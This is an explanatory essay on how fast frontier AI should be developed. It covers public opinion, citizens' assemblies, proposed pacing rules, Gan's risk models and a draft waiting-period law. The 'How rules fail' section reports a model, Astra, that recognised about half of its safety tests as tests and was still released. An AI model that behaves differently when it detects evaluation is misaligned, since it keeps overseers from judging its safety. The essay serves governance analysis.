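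A large majority saying "too fast" doesn't show which option people prefer. Suppose that, of the 64 people in every hundred who said so, 14 want a ban, 20 want a temporary pause and 30 want pacing (these three figures are invented). The other 35 who gave an opinion prefer the present speed or a faster one. In a vote between pacing and the present speed, pacing might win by 64 to 35. But if people who favour pacing would rather keep the present speed than have a ban, a ban would lose to the present speed by 65 to 34. Asking everyone to rank all the options would help, though majority preferences could still form a cycle, as in the earlier example of three futures.

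People may also misunderstand what a slowdown would involve. 80,000 Hours notes that many imagine somebody switching off ChatGPT, when a halt to new models would let everyone keep using the existing ones. And the questions leave out the downsides. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans want the United States to develop AI faster than China. A joint slowdown could satisfy both that wish and the wish for a slower pace, but a long American pause that China ignored could not. Rose (2026) adds in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that people want action on AI but disagree about what should come first and who should be responsible.

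Researchers can learn more by making people choose between complete proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for AI rules. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

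The preference for safety was weak in India, and in China it was too small to be statistically reliable. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. The study therefore found no public demand for international rules in the two countries whose agreement matters most for pacing. Even this method leaves out how long a cure might take to arrive under the safer rule, so it can't show how much delay people would accept.

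### Whether deliberation can keep up

Deliberation gives people time to consider such costs, but it is slow. Organisers have held more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar events worldwide, but according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, they take a lot of time and money and are hard to scale up. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members, took about nine months. If an assembly spent that long on the dangers of one frontier model, the model's replacement could already be in use when the assembly reported.

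*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies should be given only work that suits them, such as judging how much risk is acceptable, and not working out what went wrong in a technical incident. Before an emergency, an assembly could set limits on what officials may do, such as how long they may halt training without a vote in parliament. Officials could then act within hours, and another assembly could judge afterwards whether they had kept to the limits.

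AI might also speed up deliberation by translating, summarising arguments and moderating discussions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks it could let tens of thousands of people take part, but warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such a process. AI companies also have an interest in how their models summarise arguments about how fast those companies should go.

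Supporters of pacing say that if deliberation can't keep up with the technology, that is a reason to slow the technology. People learn about a technology largely by trial and error, and some errors take a long time to appear. Asbestos workers developed lung cancer only after about 20 years. American companies sold 1,000-megawatt nuclear reactors before they had learned much from running smaller ones. When many new systems arrive at once, each also gets less attention from the people who check them. The July 2026 staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* includes stronger oversight among the things society may need more time for.

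This argument is somewhat circular, because somebody would have to slow AI down before the public could discuss whether to do so. A short halt with a fixed end date would be easier to justify than an open-ended one, since it would leave the main decision open. But by the earlier calculation, even a six-month delay could lead to as many as 31 million deaths. An assembly can also meet while development continues, which would do much less harm, as long as it reports before the decision becomes irreversible.

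Accelerationists can fairly reply that people who want to stop a project will use any consultation to delay it. Opponents of power lines and wind farms have sued over impact statements to delay the projects, and a developer may give up even if the opponents would have lost in court. A deadline for the assembly reduces this danger only if the decision goes ahead when the deadline passes.

### Who sets the question and who has to listen

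Organisers can shape the result through the questions they ask. Meta says the guiding questions of the 2025 forum were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Those are sensible questions for companies to ask, but they assume the companies will build agents. Stanford had universities and non-profit groups check the briefing materials for balance, which guards against slanted answers but not missing questions. The Danish panels had a better safeguard because the participants wrote the questions themselves. An assembly on AI's pace could likewise let its members add an option or call a witness the organisers hadn't chosen.

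Governments can ignore the public's recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's 149 proposals "without filter", but the 2021 climate law weakened or left out many of them. About 150 randomly chosen EU citizens discussed subjects including AI and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports only that these will inform the Commission's work. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes that policymakers are not really listening.

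Making an assembly's decisions binding would create a different problem, because nobody elected its members and voters couldn't remove them. Ireland avoided this by combining an assembly with a referendum. In 2017 most of the assembly's 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, parliament must respond to a citizens' assembly and give reasons for rejecting its proposals. People who didn't take part may accept such results if they learn how the participants reached them. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, found that people were willing to do so in three American cases, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests using media coverage to spread the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions.

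### People who are not in the room

An American or Chinese decision about AI would affect billions of people who have no vote in either country. International panels are possible. In 2009 the Danish Board of Technology coordinated discussions of climate policy among about 4,000 people in 38 countries. The climate summit in Copenhagen that year still ended without a binding treaty. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI now wants international talks on AI to include global deliberation.

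In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare only for fear that the others will give up. If the race is like this, countries that trusted each other would all prefer to slow down. Outside evaluators could supply evidence that everyone was complying, but rival governments might not believe evaluators whom the companies had brought in and who used the companies' own definitions of danger. They might be more willing to believe a representative assembly.

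Whether this would work depends on the payoffs. In Gan's table, a country did better by advancing even when it knew the other would pause, and witnesses cannot remove that temptation. An assembly could help persuade countries that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead, but the agreement would still need inspectors and penalties.

In an essay quoted in Noema, Landemore has also proposed consulting people through the AI products they already use. That could reach far more people than any assembly, but users are not a random sample of humanity. The method would leave out people who can't afford AI or refuse to use it, and some of them may have the most to say about its pace.

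People who don't exist yet can't take part. Since 2015, some residents of the Japanese town of Yahaba have discussed local policy as if they lived there in 2060, and they have tended to propose bolder long-term plans than people speaking for the present. This role-play makes participants think about later generations, although it can't show what those generations would want. It also works only if the organisers decide that future people should count, which someone with a person-affecting view might dispute.

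### A checklist for judging a comparison

A government or company can hold hearings on a technology after it has made up its mind. The following questions can help readers tell whether it really compared the alternatives.

1. Was the decision still open? A comparison means little if the organisers have already signed the contracts or spent most of the money.
2. Did the options include carrying on as now, and at least one that the organisers disliked?
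3. Does the stated purpose rule out some options in advance, as "staying ahead of China" would rule out most slowdowns?
4. Is each option specific about what it limits, for how long, who checks, and what happens if rivals don't join?
5. Did every option get the same treatment? It is unfair to compare a pause that works perfectly with a race that goes badly, or the reverse.
6. Did the comparison include the costs of waiting as well as the dangers of going ahead, and show who would bear each of them?
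7. Who paid for the process, wrote the briefing and chose the experts? Could opponents correct the material or add an option?
8. Did the participants resemble the people who would live with the result, and did anyone speak for people abroad and future generations?
9. Did the organisers publish opinions before and after, results from a control group, and the views of the minority?
10. Did the decision-maker have to answer the findings in writing, and could a different result have changed the decision?

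## Turning the choice into a rule

Any pace a government chooses has to become a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. An instruction to slow down until AI is safe would be too vague, because a company and its critics could honestly disagree about whether the company had obeyed it.

### What the rules limit

AI companies divide their compute among serving customers, capability research (which makes models more capable) and safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests rules for American companies, and Gan lists the example values:

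- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which all compute serves customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research. This leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research.
- A lag, under which companies do AI research only with models from at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

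Gan adds a pause during which the freed compute goes to safety research, because Amodei wants companies to use extra time that way. In November 2026, company leaders proposed two more rules, a waiting period and a limit on capability.

| Rule | What it limits | What inspectors must observe | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without safety research | All research on models | That no compute trains or improves models | Risk |
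| Pause with safety research | Capability research | That capability research has stopped and its compute goes to safety work | Risk |
| Minimum shares | Compute for capability research | How companies use their compute | Risk |
| Lag | Which models can help with research | Which models researchers use | Risk |
| Waiting period | Research use of each new model | When training ended and which models researchers use | Risk |
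| Cap on monthly risk | The danger | The danger itself | Delay |
| Limit on capability | How capable models may be | Each model's capability and safeguards | Delay |

The last column matters because nobody knows how productive safety research is. With a fixed pause or fixed shares, the delay is predictable, but it protects people much less if safety research turns out to be weak. With a cap on risk, weak research lengthens the delay instead. Gan chose a cap that causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed. The delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

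Rules that cause the same delay can have very different effects on risk. In Gan's scenario, a 21-month lag and a 7.7 per cent limit on capability research both delay development by a year. The lag causes most of its delay near the end, when models improve fastest and older ones are furthest behind, so the most dangerous systems stay in use for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, the lag would raise the probability of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for the research limit.

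The AI Futures Project's example shares are stricter. Gan assumes that companies now spend half their compute on capability research. Cutting that to 5 per cent would make the research about a third as fast, and development would take about 33 months instead of 18 by Gan's formula. That is three months longer than the scenario allows before a rival might catch up.

A government could also require more safety research without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers taking the compute from customers. In the main example, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during development, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. For the same loss of services, none of the tested rules that also cut capability research lowers the risk by as much as one more percentage point. Slowing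 capability research looks better if companies can't easily switch its compute to customers once development ends, because finishing early is then worth less to customers.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

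The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, giving people time to study each model first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic's own 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety work, and the company may lengthen it over time. A nine-month lag would be about 20 times as long as the current wait.

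Häggström supposes that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days take 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

### A limit on capability

Altman and Brockman's proposed limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities could rise as safeguards improve and people's own abilities grow, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building a more powerful system. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor what a model does.

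Altman and Brockman want to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. It also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at hard problems while its perplexity stayed the same.

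The proposal doesn't specify a first limit, a penalty, or who would check compliance. Companies would agree on the standards among themselves, whereas Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the legal power to block a model's training or release. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common standards. It stopped training and testing its most capable models in September to work on safety, and says it lost ground to competitors as a result.

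### Speed limits that respond to evidence

People can learn about a technology by doing, which means scaling it up and seeing what happens. This is dangerous if nobody can scale it back down. They can also learn by waiting, keeping the technology at its present scale because some side effects take years to appear. This is safer but postpones the benefits. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a government should regulate a firm that learns in both ways and may want to go faster than is good for society.

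The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the government caps the level the technology may reach, based on what it has learned so far. The cap limits how much the firm can scale up the technology at once. The firm may go more slowly, and it pays no tax or penalty while it stays within the cap.

The government chooses the caps by working out what it would do if it ran the technology itself. Suppose it would hold the technology at level 1 this year, then move to level 3 next year if no harm had appeared and stay at level 1 otherwise. Those levels become the caps. A firm that privately discovers a fault can stay at level 1 even if the cap rises to 3.

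Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that this speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm learns and however much more eager it is than society. If the firm knows no more than the government, no policy can do better than the government's own plan. The harder part of the proof is showing that society never does worse than this when the firm knows more. An eager firm holds back only when it sees a good reason for caution, and that caution also benefits society.

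The second theorem is about whether the government will stick to its policy. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the government would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a firm that expected the government to give way could change its behaviour to influence the later rules.

The theorems assume that the technology is either good or bad, that the firm and the government start with the same beliefs, and that the firm learns at least as much as the government. They also assume that nobody can reverse an increase in the technology's level, and that the government can see that level and enforce the cap. The results still hold if safety work can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, as long as this doesn't become easier at larger scales.

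The model has only one firm, which cares about the same outcomes as society but weighs gains and losses differently. It leaves out the fear of losing a race. A company with that fear might push up to the cap despite bad news that would otherwise make it hold back.

The theorems support rules that respond to evidence but don't determine how many days a company should wait. Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could extend after a bad result, is closer to an adaptive speed limit than Anthropic's fixed 14 days are.

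### Promising both safety and speed

A government might want to promise both that danger will stay below a cap and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. The limit on delay is a year because the AI Futures Project estimates that a foreign rival could catch up in about that time if the American frontier stopped moving.

Gan worked out when a government can keep both promises. In the same scenario as before, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, the deadline allows 30 months in total. The cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The argument runs as follows:

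1. Without any safety research, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, about 57 times the cap.
2. Safety research therefore has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Five halvings would divide it by 32, and six would divide it by 64.
3. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. Before rounding, the total comes to 17.2 months.
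4. Only 30 months are available, so safety research must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed.

If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the halvings would take more than 34 months and no rule could satisfy both promises. Even 0.57 times the assumed productivity may not be enough, because a company that spent all its compute on safety research would never develop the final system.

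In Gan's solution, companies first put all their compute into safety research for 12 months, and capability stands still. By the end of the year they have four times as much compute, so they can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Each stage of development comes exactly a year later than it would have at full speed.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is an open question whether any rule could work.

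Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. Companies would have to switch off ChatGPT and its competitors for the first 30 months, so customers would lose all of the value during that time. The five-year loss is only 13 per cent because the services become much more valuable afterwards.

With better evidence about safety research, customers would lose less under the promises. If a government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, companies could learn for only 7.5 months. They would then put about 21 per cent of their compute into capability research and 40 per cent into safety research, leaving 39 per cent for customers. The risk would again be 8 per cent. Customers would lose only 4.1 per cent of services over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years.

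The policy also relies on early research protecting later models. If half of safety knowledge became useless as models improved, the policy would fail even at the assumed productivity. One reason to take this possibility seriously is the earlier warning from Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly.

In that case a later pause may be better, especially if stronger models make safety research more productive. If half of the knowledge is lost and productivity triples during development, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. However, starting then instead of immediately lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

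A government that has promised a cap can't freely choose when to start a pause, either. With a looser cap of 0.15 a month, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 keep the danger within the cap. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting protection, and later ones start after the danger has passed the cap.

As before, the main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. One is that a system of outside risk assessment would lower the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce the same result, a month of safety research at the usual share of compute would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

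Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent and everything else, including the cap, stayed the same, the final hazard would have to fall only about fourfold, which would take at least six months instead of 17.

A monthly cap also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. The learn-first policy is much safer because its hazard is far below the cap most of the time. A government that cares about total risk could instead set a limit for the whole period.

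### How rules fail

A rule that requires a delay can fail because outsiders can't verify the delay, as with Anthropic's postponed training run. Minimum shares of compute are just as hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in charge less than a year later.

Evaluators inside a company can see more, but the company may control what they publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI development was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. Outsiders should be suspicious of a conclusion when they can't see the data behind it.

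Another weakness is that developers may decide for themselves whether their exit conditions have been met. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The model recognised about half of the safety tests as tests, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

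Companies can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, then changed them as competition increased.

Still, some revision is necessary. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should issue imperfect commitments early and keep improving them, because a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. A law could allow revisions but apply them only to models whose training hasn't started. Companies could then learn from experience without weakening a limit that a finished model was about to reach.

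Exempt work can grow until the rule limits very little. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work during its 14-day wait. The distinction is hard to draw even for an honest company, because legitimate safety research can make models more capable. If a company reports more and more safety work while its models keep improving as fast as before, some of that work is probably capability research.

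The main problem with a cap on risk is that assessors may be guessing at the risk. If the true hazard is 1 per cent a month, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 89 per cent. If it is 5 per cent a month, the chance is still 55 per cent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that the lower estimate was right. Warning signs would include estimates that always fall just below the cap, or assessors whose estimates for the same model differ tenfold.

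Mowshowitz worries that companies could write risk reports to satisfy the law without being candid. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with California's law and another that it treats as the real one.

Assessors also need enough staff and the power to refuse approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them. If the agency missed its deadline, developers could release their models anyway.

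A regulator given more power could misuse it. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An expiry date and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, though large companies could still lobby for a renewal that suited them.

### A draft rule

The following draft combines a waiting period with a minimum share of compute for safety research. The numbers are illustrative.

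| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Developers register every large training run with a public agency before it starts. The rule applies when a model scores higher than every existing model on the agency's private tests. |
| Limit | For 60 days, the developer may not use the model or its outputs for capability research. It may use older models, and it may sell the new one once that model passes the usual release tests. |
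| Use of the time | The developer spends at least 25 per cent of its compute on safety research during the wait. It gives the results to the agency, which publishes them unless they are dangerous. |
| Assessor | The agency appoints and pays evaluators who work inside the company. They can inspect training records, and they decide what counts as safety research. |
| Exit condition | The wait ends when the evaluators certify that people can reliably monitor the model and that it has passed tests for dangerous behaviour. If the review is unfinished or inconclusive, the wait continues for 30 days at a time. After 180 days, a court must approve each extension. |
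| Expiry | The law lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it. The agency reviews the tests every six months, and changes apply only to training runs that have not started. |

The 60 days are the lower end of Amodei's range. Six 60-day waits, one for each generation in Häggström's example, would add up to about a year, roughly the delay that Gan's scenario allows. Repeated extensions could exceed that delay, so the court would need evidence about foreign rivals as well as the model.

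In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues offer criteria for judging such a rule. They want measures to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, to leave the spread of existing AI alone, and to do little harm if the danger proves small. The draft does fairly well on these criteria because it restricts research but lets people keep using AI products. Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that is likely to be misused. The draft treats all domestic companies alike, but it doesn't bind foreign ones, and it gives the agency considerable power.

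People's values would affect the details. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might remove the 180-day limit on extensions made without a court's approval. Someone who is seriously ill might accept the 60 days but want the court involved much sooner.

Suppose a company finishes training a record-breaking model on 1 March. Under Anthropic's present rule, its researchers could use the model to develop the next one from 15 March. Under the draft, they would have to wait until at least 30 April. If the evaluators then couldn't tell whether the model was safe, as happened to OpenAI's testers with Astra, the wait would continue until 30 May. The company could spend those 30 days building tests the model didn't recognise.
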